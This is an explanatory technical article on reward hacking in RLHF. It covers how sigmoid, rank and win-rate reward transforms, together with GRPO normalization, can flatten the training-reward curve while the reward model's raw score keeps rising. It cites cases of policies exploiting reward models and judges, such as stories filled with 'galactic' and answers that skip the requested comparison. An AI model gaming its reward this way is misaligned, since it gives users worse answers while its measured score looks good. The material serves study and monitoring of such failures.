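# Do bounded and relative rewards reduce reward exploitation, or only flatten the training curve?

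## What is reward exploitation, and why do people read it off the training curve?

Reward exploitation, or reward hacking, happens when a language model in training raises its score under a reward model without giving better responses. A reward model is a network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number estimating the response's quality. Developers use it in place of human graders because paying people to grade every response in a training run would be too expensive. The estimate contains errors, and training can raise the score by exploiting them as well as by improving the responses.

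The setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides into three steps. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and then adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its responses higher. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer, and developers have largely moved to rewards based on such checks. But no program can check a short story or a counselling session, and Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, argue that reward models built on human preferences remain valuable for such tasks.

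### From preference pairs to a score

The training data consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better one marked. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response drafts a polite apology with a new deadline. The other advises the student to blame a busy schedule and let the professor deal with it. A labeller picks the first. Labellers can also rank several responses at once. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that labellers ranked between four and nine responses per prompt for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs.

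To turn choices into scores, developers nearly always use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(y) is the score of response y, then

$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \text{sigmoid}(r(y) - r(y')), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to win. A lead of 1 point gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 points gives it 95%. Zeng and colleagues explain the formula by supposing that a person perceives each response's score plus some random noise and picks the response with the larger total. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, the probability of picking a response is exactly the sigmoid of its lead. Fitting the reward model means adjusting the network to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

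The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. Since both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, the added constant could be 10 for one prompt and −4 for another, and the preference data would look the same. A raw score (the reward model's output before any transformation) of 5 on a poem and 2 on a tax question therefore does not mean that the poem was better. Zeng and colleagues make the same point statistically, noting that many reward functions fit the preferences equally well and that one must fix the score of some reference response to get a unique answer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, handle this by shifting each reward model so that the starting model's responses average zero. Others subtract the score of a reference response to the same prompt, which gives a centred score.

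The average raw score over a fixed set of prompts can still be compared with the same average earlier in training, because each prompt's constant cancels. Changes in a training curve of raw scores can therefore be interpreted, but not its level.

The reward model that Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained for their main comparison in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* agreed with the recorded preference on about 70% of test pairs, and the counselling reward model of Baldo and colleagues agreed on about 78%. Some of the misses reflect noisy human labels. The rest are the reward model's own mistakes, which a policy can learn to exploit during training.

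### From a score to an update

The policy is the language model being trained. At each step, it produces responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. The training algorithm then converts each score into an advantage, a signed weight that determines whether the response is made more or less likely, and how strongly.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the classic algorithm for this step, computes advantages using a critic, a second network that is often as large as the policy. The critic learns to predict the coming reward at each token (a word or piece of a word), and a response that earns more reward than predicted gets a positive advantage. PPO also clips its updates to limit how far each one moves a token's probability. Training the critic takes memory and can fail, particularly when rewards become very large.

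Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the critic. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares them with one another:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

A group of four responses with raw scores 0.1, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.5 has a mean score of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The table gives the advantages that GRPO and two related methods compute from these scores.

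| Raw score | GRPO | Without the division | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.4 | −0.7 | −0.93 |
| 0.7 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.13 |
| 0.9 | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.13 |
| 1.5 | +1.4 | +0.7 | +0.93 |

The update makes the last response much more likely and the first much less likely, and barely changes the probabilities of the two in the middle. Adding 10 to all four scores would not change these numbers, and it shouldn't, because the constant offset in the reward model's scores is arbitrary.

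Dividing by the standard deviation can also amplify noise. If the four scores shrink to 0.01, 0.07, 0.09 and 0.15, their spread may be only noise, but the GRPO column stays exactly the same. Lambert describes this as a bias toward prompts on which the responses hardly differ. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division for that reason, and Baldo and colleagues drop it too. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which *Back to Basics* (2024) brought to language models, never had it. RLOO compares each response with the mean of the *other* responses in the group, which equals the undivided version times G/(G − 1), or 4/3 for a group of four. "Trained with GRPO" can therefore refer to two different treatments of the same scores, so it helps to check which one a given experiment used.

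Most RLHF runs also put a price on drifting away from the starting model. In the common form, the policy trains on

$$r(x,y) - \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big]$$

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to response y on prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the starting model's probability for the same response. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the bracket is the KL divergence between the two models, in nats (units of the natural logarithm). It is zero when the models behave identically. At 10 nats, the policy's typical response is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times more probable under the policy than under the starting model. For comparison, sampling 60,000 responses from the starting model and keeping only the top scorer also lands about 10 nats away, by the formula that Gao and colleagues use.

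The whole subtracted term is the KL penalty, and the coefficient β sets its strength. The penalty is largest when the policy favours text that the starting model would almost never write. The InstructGPT team added it explicitly to restrain overoptimization. GRPO usually puts the KL term directly into the training objective instead of subtracting it from the reward, and many recent runs that train models to reason omit it.

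### What exploitation looks like

Baldo and colleagues trained a model to write short stories against a reward model fitted to readers' preferences. Within two hundred training steps, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt had asked for. The reward model gave higher scores to stories on a cosmic theme, although nobody had labelled "galactic" as a mark of good fiction.

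Other cases are harder to spot. In one of Fu and colleagues' PPO runs without any transform, a user asked for help comparing the price of a Caribbean trip with one to Las Vegas. The model produced a fluent, friendly account of beaches, snorkelling and spa services but made no comparison. Each sentence would pass on its own, so the failure is visible only in the response as a whole. Training a reward model on mostly sensible answers does little to teach it to recognise this kind of failure.

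True quality is how good a response is by the standard the reward model was meant to capture. Reward exploitation is raising the raw score in ways that do not raise true quality. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) restates a formal definition from Joar Skalse and colleagues, in which a proxy reward and a true reward form a hackable pair if there are two policies that they rank in strictly opposite orders. The definition only requires that such policies exist. A reward model that gets a fifth of its test pairs wrong will almost certainly meet it, so the practical question is whether a particular training run ends up at one of the bad policies.

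Overoptimization is the stage of training at which the raw score still rises while true quality stalls or falls. Exploitation can begin well before that. Early in a run, a model may learn padding and flattery alongside real improvements, and quality still rises on balance until the real improvements run out. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges and found that quality first rose and then declined as training against smaller reward models went on. They present this as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

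This is easily confused with overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones by the same measure. An overoptimized model may score very well even on new prompts. Because the measure itself is flawed, testing on new prompts with the same reward model will not reveal the problem.

### Two lines on a plot

People usually detect overoptimization by plotting the average raw score and an outside estimate of quality against training time. The outside estimate may come from human ratings, a benchmark, or a judge model (a language model that compares two responses). While both measures rise, training is working. When the raw score keeps rising but the outside estimate starts to fall, the policy is exploiting the reward model. Baldo and colleagues use this divergence as their working signal of reward hacking.

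People check the training reward far more often than they check outside judgments of quality, because training computes the reward for every response anyway, while outside judgment is slow and expensive. Gao and colleagues used an artificial judge because measuring these effects with people requires so many human labels. Some researchers recommend using the reward curve to judge quality too. Fu and colleagues, whose method passes the centred score through a sigmoid, suggest stopping when the training reward plateaus. In their experiments, a judge model still preferred a high proportion of the trained model's responses to the starting model's around the time the curve levelled off, so a practitioner could skip many of the repeated benchmark runs.

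Transforming the reward makes a plateau in the training curve harder to interpret. A sigmoid cannot return more than 1, however high the raw score climbs, and ranks within a group have the same average at every step. The transformed reward (the number used in training) is therefore flat, or bound to become flat, by construction. Its plateau may be due entirely to the transform, whereas a plateau in raw scores without a transform would be a finding about the policy. Readers can therefore no longer use the plot to detect the divergence it was meant to reveal.

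People who read such a plateau as good news are usually making two inferences at once, and each can fail without the other.

One inference is that a flat transformed reward means a flat raw score. Whether that holds depends on the transform, and a bounded or relative reward doesn't guarantee it. It is easy to check by plotting the raw score too, since the reward model already produces it before the transform. In Fu and colleagues' plot of a GRPO run on Llama 3.1 8B with the sigmoid, the raw score kept rising late in training while the judge model's verdicts got worse, though the decline was milder than without the sigmoid.

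The other inference, from a flat raw score to steady quality, is arguably harder to justify, though it sounds safer. A raw score combines real quality with the reward model's errors, and both can change while the total stays constant. Suppose a policy gradually drops the caveats that a medical answer needs, which lowers its score by 0.4 points, and gradually learns to open with a compliment, which raises it by 0.4. The raw score stays flat while the answers get worse. A flat score also doesn't show that the policy has stopped changing. Gao and colleagues point out that a model can move away from its starting point in directions that have no effect on the reward. A KL divergence that keeps growing under a flat raw score would be a reason for suspicion, but determining whether the changes are for better or worse requires a measure of quality that training has not been optimizing.

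## Why can the plotted reward go flat while the reward model's score keeps rising?

A training script normally plots the average of the reward it trains on, which here is the transformed reward. The transform determines how much of a rise in the reward model's score that average can show, and for how long.

### Ceilings and sigmoids

The simplest bounded transform is a hard ceiling,

$$\min(r, c)$$

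which passes the raw score r through unchanged up to c and returns c for anything higher. Fu and colleagues tried a ceiling of 5.0 with PPO. Under that ceiling, responses with raw scores of 4, 6 and 20 earn 4, 5 and 5. The plotted average rises normally while most responses score below 5, then bends. Once every response is above 5, it stays at exactly 5 whatever the raw scores do next.

A ceiling on the raw score takes effect at different points on different prompts because the reward model's scores contain an arbitrary constant for each prompt. If the constant is +6 for a recipe and −6 for a tax question, the recipe answers may hit the ceiling at the first step while the tax answers never reach it. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues point out that this is true of every nonlinear transform (*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, 2024). Centring the scores before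 transforming them avoids the problem.

Fu and colleagues call their sigmoid method Preference as Reward (PAR). It averages over M reference responses:

$$\text{PAR}(y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \text{sigmoid}\big(r(y) - r(y_{\text{ref}}^{m})\big)$$

The references come from the starting model, ten per prompt by default. Each term is the Bradley-Terry probability that y beats one reference. The batch average therefore estimates how often the policy would beat the starting model if the reward model were right. It starts at about 0.5, because the policy and the starting model are identical at first, and it cannot exceed 1.

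Wang, Nagpal and colleagues use the logarithm of the same function, which they call the log-sigmoid-centred transformation (LSC):

$$\text{LSC}(y) = \log \text{sigmoid}\big(r(y) - r_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Their reference is meant to be an already good enough response. For helpfulness, they estimate the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on the prompt. For harmlessness, they use the score of a stock refusal. LSC cannot exceed 0, but it has no lower limit. Far below the reference, it almost equals the centred score, so a centred score of −8 gives an LSC of −8.0003.

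| Centred score | Sigmoid (PAR, one reference) | Log-sigmoid (LSC) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | −0.693 |
| 1 | 0.731 | −0.313 |
| 2 | 0.881 | −0.127 |
| 4 | 0.982 | −0.018 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | −0.0003 |

The plotted reward can go flat when scores reach saturation, the region where a large change in raw score barely changes the transformed reward. If the sigmoid column is plotted 10 cm high on an axis from 0 to 1, raising every response from a centred score of 0 to 4 lifts the line by 4.8 cm. Raising them all from 4 to 8, the same gain in raw score, lifts it by less than 2 mm, which ordinary variation between batches would easily hide. Rounding can also erase small differences. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, any value above about 0.998 rounds to exactly 1, and the sigmoid passes that point at a centred score of about 6.2.

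The flattening is deliberate. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues compare a response that beats a good reference 99% of the time with one that beats it 99.9% of the time, a difference of 2.3 points in raw score. With a KL coefficient of 1, a policy fully optimized on raw scores would favour the second response by an extra factor of ten, compared with 1.01 under LSC. A person would see little difference between the two responses, and the reward model probably can't distinguish them reliably, so it makes sense to ignore the gap in training. The gap still matters for monitoring, because a developer would want to know if a policy keeps gaining points where the reward model is unreliable.

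The reward can also saturate without the responses improving. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training the language model Beam with a reward model that compared each response with an anchor response. The reward model's numerical preferences saturated during training, giving near-maximal rewards for little or no difference in quality. Training worked better when the reward model only picked the better response.

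Of the two sigmoid-based curves, LSC responds much more than PAR to improvements in very low-scoring responses. If three responses have a centred score of 8 and a fourth improves from −8 to −4, the LSC average rises from −2.0 to −1.0, while the PAR average rises only from 0.750 to 0.754. A steep climb in an LSC curve may therefore come entirely from the policy improving its worst answers. Neither curve would change much if the other three responses went from 8 to 16.

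### Ranks and win rates

Group Ordinal Policy Optimization, which Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) introduced in *GOPO*, keeps only the order of the raw scores within a group. If ρ is a response's place, with 1 for the highest raw score and G for the lowest, its advantage is

$$A_i = 2 - (\rho_i - 1)\,\frac{4}{G-1}$$

A group of four responses gets advantages of 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2. The average is always zero because the advantages are symmetric around zero. The mean squared advantage is also constant for a given group size G, at 4(G + 1)/(3(G − 1)). For the groups of eight that Choi and colleagues used, it is 1.71 at every step, so plotting the variance would be no more informative than plotting the mean.

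Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, train an image generator by comparing the images in a group with one another. Each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}[\,i \text{ beats } j\,]$$

where the indicator is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. GRPO then turns these win rates into advantages in the usual way. The method carries over directly to text, and *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) includes it as a baseline for long-form writing.

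The average win rate in a group is always 1/2. A group of G responses contains G(G − 1)/2 pairs, and each comparison hands out exactly one win, so there are G(G − 1)/2 wins in total. Each response's wins are divided by G − 1, and the average divides by G:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} w_i = \frac{1}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{G-1}\cdot\frac{G(G-1)}{2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

A round-robin chess tournament works the same way. Ten grandmasters share the same number of points as ten beginners.

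The proof requires each pair to produce one win, or half a win each for a tie. *Pref-GRPO* reports 112 reward-model calls per step with groups of eight, which is consistent with one call per pair across four groups of 28 pairs. The verdicts don't have to be accurate. In a robustness test, Wang, Li and colleagues reversed each verdict with a probability of 10%, and each reversed comparison still had one winner. Even random verdicts would produce the same average.

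The table compares two invented groups of four, one from early in a run and one from much later.

| Place in group | Raw score, early | Raw score, late | Win rate, both | Rank advantage, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 12.4 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 9.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 7.1 | 0.33 | −0.67 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 7.0 | 0 | −2 |
| Average | 0.8 | 9.0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The average raw score has risen more than elevenfold, but the last two columns have not changed. They would also be the same if the groups came in the opposite order and the policy were getting worse.

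Those two columns contain the same information. When the comparisons come from a single raw score, the rank advantage equals 4w − 2, so the methods differ only in scale. Wang, Li and colleagues tested this kind of method, turning ordinary scores into win rates. A model that judges pairs directly can also produce cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Cycles narrow the spread of the win rates but leave the average at 1/2.

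Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that a policy can keep learning while its average reward stays constant. When each response's reward is its win rate within the group, the group's average cannot change, whatever the policy does, but GRPO still updates on the individual win rates. Each comparison moves reward from the loser to the winner, and the policy becomes more likely to write like the winner. The next group may score higher on the reward model, but its win rates still add up to the same total.

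A policy can also exploit its judge while the average reward stays constant. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of training on feedback from AI judges, includes a preliminary test in which a judge saw two solutions and gave 1 to the better and 0 to the other, so the average reward was always 0.5. The policy exploited the judge faster than in a baseline where the judge graded solutions one at a time, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness.

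### Fixed and moving references

PAR and the within-group win rate both measure how often a response beats something else, but their curves are very different because they compare the response with different things. PAR compares it with the starting model, which never changes, so the average can climb from 0.5 towards 1 as the policy's scores improve. The climb is informative until the sigmoid saturates.

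Now keep the sigmoid but draw the reference from the current policy. For any two responses y and y′,

$$\text{sigmoid}\big(r(y)-r(y')\big) + \text{sigmoid}\big(r(y')-r(y)\big) = 1$$

If the response and the reference both come from the same model, either is equally likely to be the reference, so the expected reward is 1/2 at every step and the curve changes only through sampling noise. The sigmoid is the same function as before, so bounding the reward alone does not make the curve flat.

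Using the current policy as the opponent predates *Pref-GRPO*. *REBEL* (2024) describes a self-play method by Gokul Swamy and colleagues that samples two or more responses from the current policy and rewards each with its win rate. The reward function therefore changes at every iteration. The same response may beat 90% of the policy's output at step 100 but only 20% at step 1,000. Its raw score would be the same at both steps, so raw scores, unlike win rates against the current policy, can be compared over time.

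A developer could also replace the reference with a recent copy of the policy every few hundred steps. The curve would then climb as the policy pulls ahead of the copy and drop back to 0.5 at each replacement. Someone who did not know the schedule could easily mistake the drops for training failures.

### Drift inside a flat average

A curve with a fixed reference can also go flat well below its limit. Suppose a batch covers 100 prompts. The policy's centred score is 5 on 90 of them and 0 on the rest, so the average sigmoid is 0.944. Later in training, the centred score has risen to 10 on those 90 prompts and fallen to −0.24 on the rest, but the average sigmoid is still 0.944.

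The average centred score has meanwhile doubled, from 4.5 to 9.0. On the saturated prompts, a rise of 5 points added only 0.006 to the plotted average, and a loss of a quarter of a point on a few unsaturated prompts cancelled that gain. The policy's scores are still rising fast on most prompts and falling slightly on the rest, but the plot looks the same as if the policy had stopped changing.

If the log contains only the average reward, inverting the sigmoid does not recover the average centred score. Inverting 0.944 gives a centred score of 2.8, which is wrong for both moments. With one reference per prompt, a developer could recover the centred scores by inverting each response's reward before averaging, provided rounding had not turned many of the rewards into 1. A hard ceiling and a rank cannot be inverted. Saving the raw score before transforming it is much easier.

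### Logging the raw score

Some researchers plot the reward model's raw score. Choi and colleagues plot the average raw score of the responses and call it the training reward, which is why their curves rise even though the rank advantages always average zero. Fu and colleagues also plot the raw score on test prompts. Since "reward" on the vertical axis can mean either the raw score or the bounded or relative reward computed from it, readers need to check which one a paper plotted before drawing conclusions from the curve's shape.

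The raw average shows whether the policy is still raising the reward model's score. Subtracting the reference scores also shows how far into saturation the responses are. The full distribution is more useful than an average. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues drew histograms of centred scores for models at roughly the same KL divergence, and found that the models trained with LSC had fewer very high scores and fewer very low ones. An average would have combined these two effects, which move it in opposite directions. Logging the median, the 95th percentile and the share of responses with a centred score above 4 takes almost no extra computation.

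A judge that only compares pairs produces no raw score to log. The developer can instead save some of the starting model's responses and periodically have the same judge compare them with the policy's current responses. Training can still use within-group win rates while the plot shows the policy's win rate against the saved responses. That curve will also flatten once the policy wins nearly every comparison, so a long run may also need stronger responses to compare against.

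Successful training also raises the raw score, so a rise alone doesn't show exploitation. In Fu and colleagues' GRPO runs with PAR, the raw score and a judge model's win rate rose together on Qwen3-4B-Base, unlike in the Llama 3.1 8B run described earlier. Because the raw score rose in both cases, its direction could not distinguish the good run from the bad one.

PAR's average reward offers a partial check because it predicts a win rate that can be tested. An average of 0.9 means the reward model predicts that the policy will beat the starting model in 90% of comparisons. Fu and colleagues compared these predictions with a judge model's verdicts across several training methods. The two agreed fairly well at first, but the relationship weakened once the predicted win rate passed about 0.8. A single response reaches 0.8 at a centred score of 1.4, where the sigmoid is still rising visibly.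 The reward model may therefore become unreliable well before the curve flattens, and a developer who waits for the plateau to check quality could be too late.

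## Does capping the reward also weaken the push on the policy?

A transform that flattens the reward curve sometimes also stops pushing the policy towards higher raw scores, which makes the flat curve less worrying. This depends on whether the training algorithm rescales rewards when it turns them into advantages, as GRPO does in its usual form.

### Without rescaling, the push fades

At a reward of s, the slope of the sigmoid is s(1 − s). Under algorithms that skip GRPO's division by the standard deviation, such as RLOO and Dr. GRPO, two responses whose raw scores differ by a small amount d get advantages that differ by about s(1 − s)d. The slope is 0.25 at a centred score of 0, 0.105 at 2, 0.018 at 4 and 0.0025 at 6. A small increase in raw score at 6 therefore raises the advantage by about 1% as much as the same increase at 0.

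The KL penalty does not shrink in the same way, so it gains relative weight. The policy that best trades average reward against a KL penalty with coefficient β gives each response a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, \exp\!\big(\text{reward}(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Fu and colleagues set β to 0.005 in their main PPO experiments. With that value, a rise in centred score from 0 to 1 increases a response's optimal log-probability, relative to the starting model, by 46 nats. A rise from 6 to 7 increases it by only 0.31 nats, which makes the response about 1.4 times as probable. With raw scores, every one-point rise would add 200 nats. Real runs stop far short of this optimum, but the numbers show how a penalty that hardly matters early in training can hold the policy back once the sigmoid saturates.

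Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, can offset this weakening because it divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size. If rewards saturate on every prompt together and there is no KL term, Adam gradually scales the shrunken gradients back up. Saturation more reliably weakens a prompt's push on the policy relative to the KL penalty or to prompts that have not saturated.

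### Dividing by the group's spread restores it

GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels that shrinkage. Suppose four responses to one prompt have centred scores of 6, 7, 8 and 9. The sigmoid turns these into rewards that span only about 0.002, with a standard deviation of 0.00092. The table gives the advantages with and without the division.

| Centred score | Sigmoid reward | Raw, divided | Sigmoid, divided | Raw, undivided | Sigmoid, undivided |
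|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.99753 | −1.34 | −1.64 | −1.5 | −0.00151 |
| 7 | 0.99909 | −0.45 | +0.05 | −0.5 | +0.00005 |
| 8 | 0.99966 | +0.45 | +0.68 | +0.5 | +0.00063 |
| 9 | 0.99988 | +1.34 | +0.91 | +1.5 | +0.00084 |

Without the division, the sigmoid makes the advantages of the best and worst responses at least 990 times smaller. The division makes them about as large as the advantages from raw scores. A plot would show an average reward of 0.999 for this group, so training would look finished.

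Going further into saturation barely changes the advantages. For centred scores above about 4, the sigmoid is very close to 1 − e⁻ᶜ, where c is the centred score. Adding a point to every score in the group therefore shrinks every shortfall from 1 by a factor of e (about 2.7). The standard deviation shrinks by the same factor, so dividing by it cancels the change. Scores of 10, 11, 12 and 13 produce the same advantages as the table, to within 0.001.

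GRPO code adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, which stops the cancellation when the standard deviation is very small. In verl, an open-source training library, the default constant is 0.000001. For the group in the table, this lowers the advantages by 0.1%, too little to show at two decimals. A constant of 0.0001 would lower them by about 10%, to −1.48, 0.05, 0.61 and 0.82. The advantages fall by half when the standard deviation equals the constant. For four scores one point apart, that happens when the scores run from roughly 13 to 16 with the smaller constant, and from 8 to 11 with the larger one. Few papers report the constant, though it can determine whether the push on a highly saturated group remains.

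The number format also affects the push. If the code stored these rewards in bfloat16, the top three would round to 1 and the lowest to 0.996, giving advantages of +0.58 for each of the top three and −1.73 for the lowest. If every raw score were one point higher, all four rewards would round to 1 and there would be no push. The verl code computes the standard deviation with G − 1 instead of G, which makes every divided advantage in the table 13% smaller. This affects raw and sigmoid rewards equally, so it doesn't change the comparison.

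### What the cap still changes

The division removes the sigmoid's scale but keeps its curve. In the table, the gap between the two best responses falls from 0.89 to 0.23, while the gap between the two worst rises from 0.89 to 1.70. The update therefore favors the 9 over the 8 less strongly and pushes the policy harder away from the 6. The response at 7 changes from negative to positive because it lies below the average raw score but slightly above the average sigmoid reward.

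This reshaping is most useful when one response has an extreme score. Suppose the centred scores are 1, 2, 3 and, from an exploit, 50. GRPO on raw scores gives advantages of −0.63, −0.58, −0.53 and +1.73, so it treats the three ordinary responses almost alike. With the sigmoid, the advantages are −1.57, −0.10, +0.60 and +1.07. The exploit's advantage is still the largest, but it is smaller than before, and the policy can learn from the differences among the other three responses.

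GRPO's division already limits how much a single extreme score can affect the advantages. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) proves that no normalized advantage can exceed √(G − 1), which is 1.73 for a group of four and 2.65 for eight. A score of 5,000 instead of 50 would hardly change the advantages. Fu and colleagues found that PAR made less difference under GRPO than under PPO. They suspect this is because GRPO has no critic for large rewards to destabilize, but the built-in limit may also contribute.

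In a group of two responses, dividing by the standard deviation leaves only the sign of the reward difference, as Gao, Shi and colleagues note. The better response gets +1 and the worse one −1, whether the reward is raw, a sigmoid or a log-sigmoid.

A hard ceiling behaves differently because it creates exact ties. With a ceiling of 5, scores of 6, 7, 8 and 9 all become 5, so every advantage is zero and only the KL penalty (if there is one) acts on that prompt. If the scores are 4.9, 6, 7 and 8, the rewards are 4.9 and three 5s. Dividing by the group's standard deviation then turns that gap of 0.1 into an advantage of −1.73 for the lowest response.

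When three responses reach the ceiling and a fourth falls slightly short, GRPO gives them the same advantages as three right answers and one wrong one. For right-or-wrong rewards, Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that the GRPO update equals the group's standard deviation times the difference between the average gradients for right and wrong answers. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the multiplier is the standard deviation squared. In a group of eight with one wrong answer, the multiplier is 0.33 with the division and 0.11 without it. Under GRPO, it is also 0.33 when one response of eight falls short of the ceiling, however small the shortfall. The push stays strong until the last response reaches the ceiling, then disappears.

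### Normalizing across the batch

PPO has no groups, but Fu and colleagues' PPO code still normalizes advantages across the whole batch. This restores their overall scale, though saturated prompts push the policy less than unsaturated ones.

Suppose a batch has two prompts with four responses each. One prompt has centred scores of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the other has the 6, 7, 8 and 9 from before. Subtracting each prompt's mean reward, as a simple stand-in for the critic, leaves a standard deviation of 0.17 across all eight rewards. Dividing by that gives the first prompt advantages between −1.87 and +1.87, and the saturated prompt advantages between −0.009 and +0.005. The policy will mostly learn from the prompt where it still has room to improve. If both prompts had scores of 6 to 9, the standard deviation would be 0.0009 and the worst response to each would again get an advantage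 of −1.64.

The effect of capping also depends on whether the KL penalty is part of the reward. In their PPO code, Fu and colleagues subtract the penalty from the reward before computing advantages, so normalization scales both by the same factor, and the penalty still gains relative weight as the sigmoid saturates. In their GRPO code, as is usual with GRPO, the penalty is separate from the reward. Normalization then enlarges the small differences in reward but not the penalty, so the penalty has about the same relative weight as it would with raw scores. The same sigmoid and β can therefore restrain a GRPO run much less than a PPO run.

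Developers can also use batch-level scaling with GRPO in Hugging Face's TRL, another training library. The *TRL documentation* describes an option that subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the batch's standard deviation. It also describes an option that turns off the division, and warns that the size of the updates then depends directly on the scale of the rewards.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trained a recommender system with GRPO, using a reward that in one version was the share of survey responders who had named a recommended item. With 40 responders, group-level scaling could give an item that one person had named the same advantage as an item all 40 had named, if it was the only hit in its group. One run on Llama-3.2-3B with this scaling diverged, with KL divergence rising from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. With batch-level scaling and the same reward,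 the model kept improving. A different model trained normally with group-level scaling once the method also controlled response length, so the divergence was a worst case.

### When close scores produce large updates

The division can also amplify noise in raw scores that lie close together, a problem that Wang, Li and colleagues, the *Pref-GRPO* team, call an illusory advantage. They noticed that reward models often give nearly identical scores to images generated from the same prompt. If Δrᵢ is an image's score minus the group mean and σ is the group's standard deviation, the advantage is Δrᵢ/σ. Leaving out clipping and the KL term, and treating σ as a constant, they move it outside the gradient:

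$$\nabla J = \frac{1}{\sigma}\; \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \Delta r_i\, \nabla \rho_i\right]$$

Here J is the training objective and ρᵢ is the ratio of the image's probability under the current policy to its probability when the policy generated it. They conclude that the gradient's size is proportional to 1/σ, so when a group's scores are close together, training magnifies the small differences between them, including those caused by the reward model's biases. In their experiments, one reward model led the image generator towards oversaturated colours and another towards unnaturally dark pictures, while the scores kept rising.

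The 1/σ rule holds for a fixed gap in score. When all the gaps shrink together, the advantages stay the same size instead of growing, so a group of nearly identical images changes the policy as much as one with real differences in quality. A saturated sigmoid also shrinks the gaps, even between scores that may have been far apart.

Wang, Li and colleagues argue that shrinking or clipping the advantages would only soften the updates, without changing what the policy learns to optimize. They use win rates instead, partly because these are more spread out than raw scores. But GRPO divides win rates by their standard deviation, as it does raw scores, so the wider spread can't make the update smaller. For example, four images with scores of 0.700, 0.701, 0.702 and 0.703 have win rates of 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1 if the judge prefers the higher-scoring image in every pair, and both sets of rewards give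 advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Any gain has to come from a judge that compares pairs more reliably than it scores single images, or from the even spacing that win rates impose on unevenly clustered scores. The rank advantages of Choi and colleagues also have a fixed size, so they don't shrink either.

### The Dark Room experiments

The most direct test of whether the division undoes a small reward is in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026). Wang trained Qwen3 models as agents that act over many steps to do household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based environment. An agent earned 10 for completing a task and 0 for failing, plus a small reward for predicting what it would observe next, such as its location and whether any objects would be visible. Simple rules compared each prediction with the actual observation, so the study used no learned reward model.

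If Φₜ is the accuracy of the prediction at step t, from 0 to 1, the extra reward at that step was λ(Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁), with λ normally 0.1. Over an episode, the intermediate terms cancel, so the total is at most 0.1, or 1% of the reward for success. In theory, that seems too small to outweigh the reward for the task.

Early in training, though, all the attempts in a group often fail. Their rewards are then

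$$R_i = C + \lambda s_i - p_i$$

where C is the shared reward for failure, sᵢ is the accumulated prediction term and pᵢ is a small penalty for invalid actions. Wang's first proposition says that, when the prediction term accounts for most of the spread within such a group,

$$A_i \;\to\; \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\sigma_s}$$

where s̄ and σₛ are the mean and standard deviation of the sᵢ. The coefficient λ appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. Making the prediction reward ten times smaller leaves the update the same.

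Wang tested this on the 4-billion-parameter model with λ at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages in all-fail groups were about ±7.3, ±9.1 and ±7.2, with no trend as λ rose tenfold. They could exceed the limit of 1.73 for a group of four because the code normalized over every step of all four attempts, up to 200 values. All three runs collapsed, with final success rates of 1%, 0% and 1%, compared with 49.5% for a baseline without the prediction reward.

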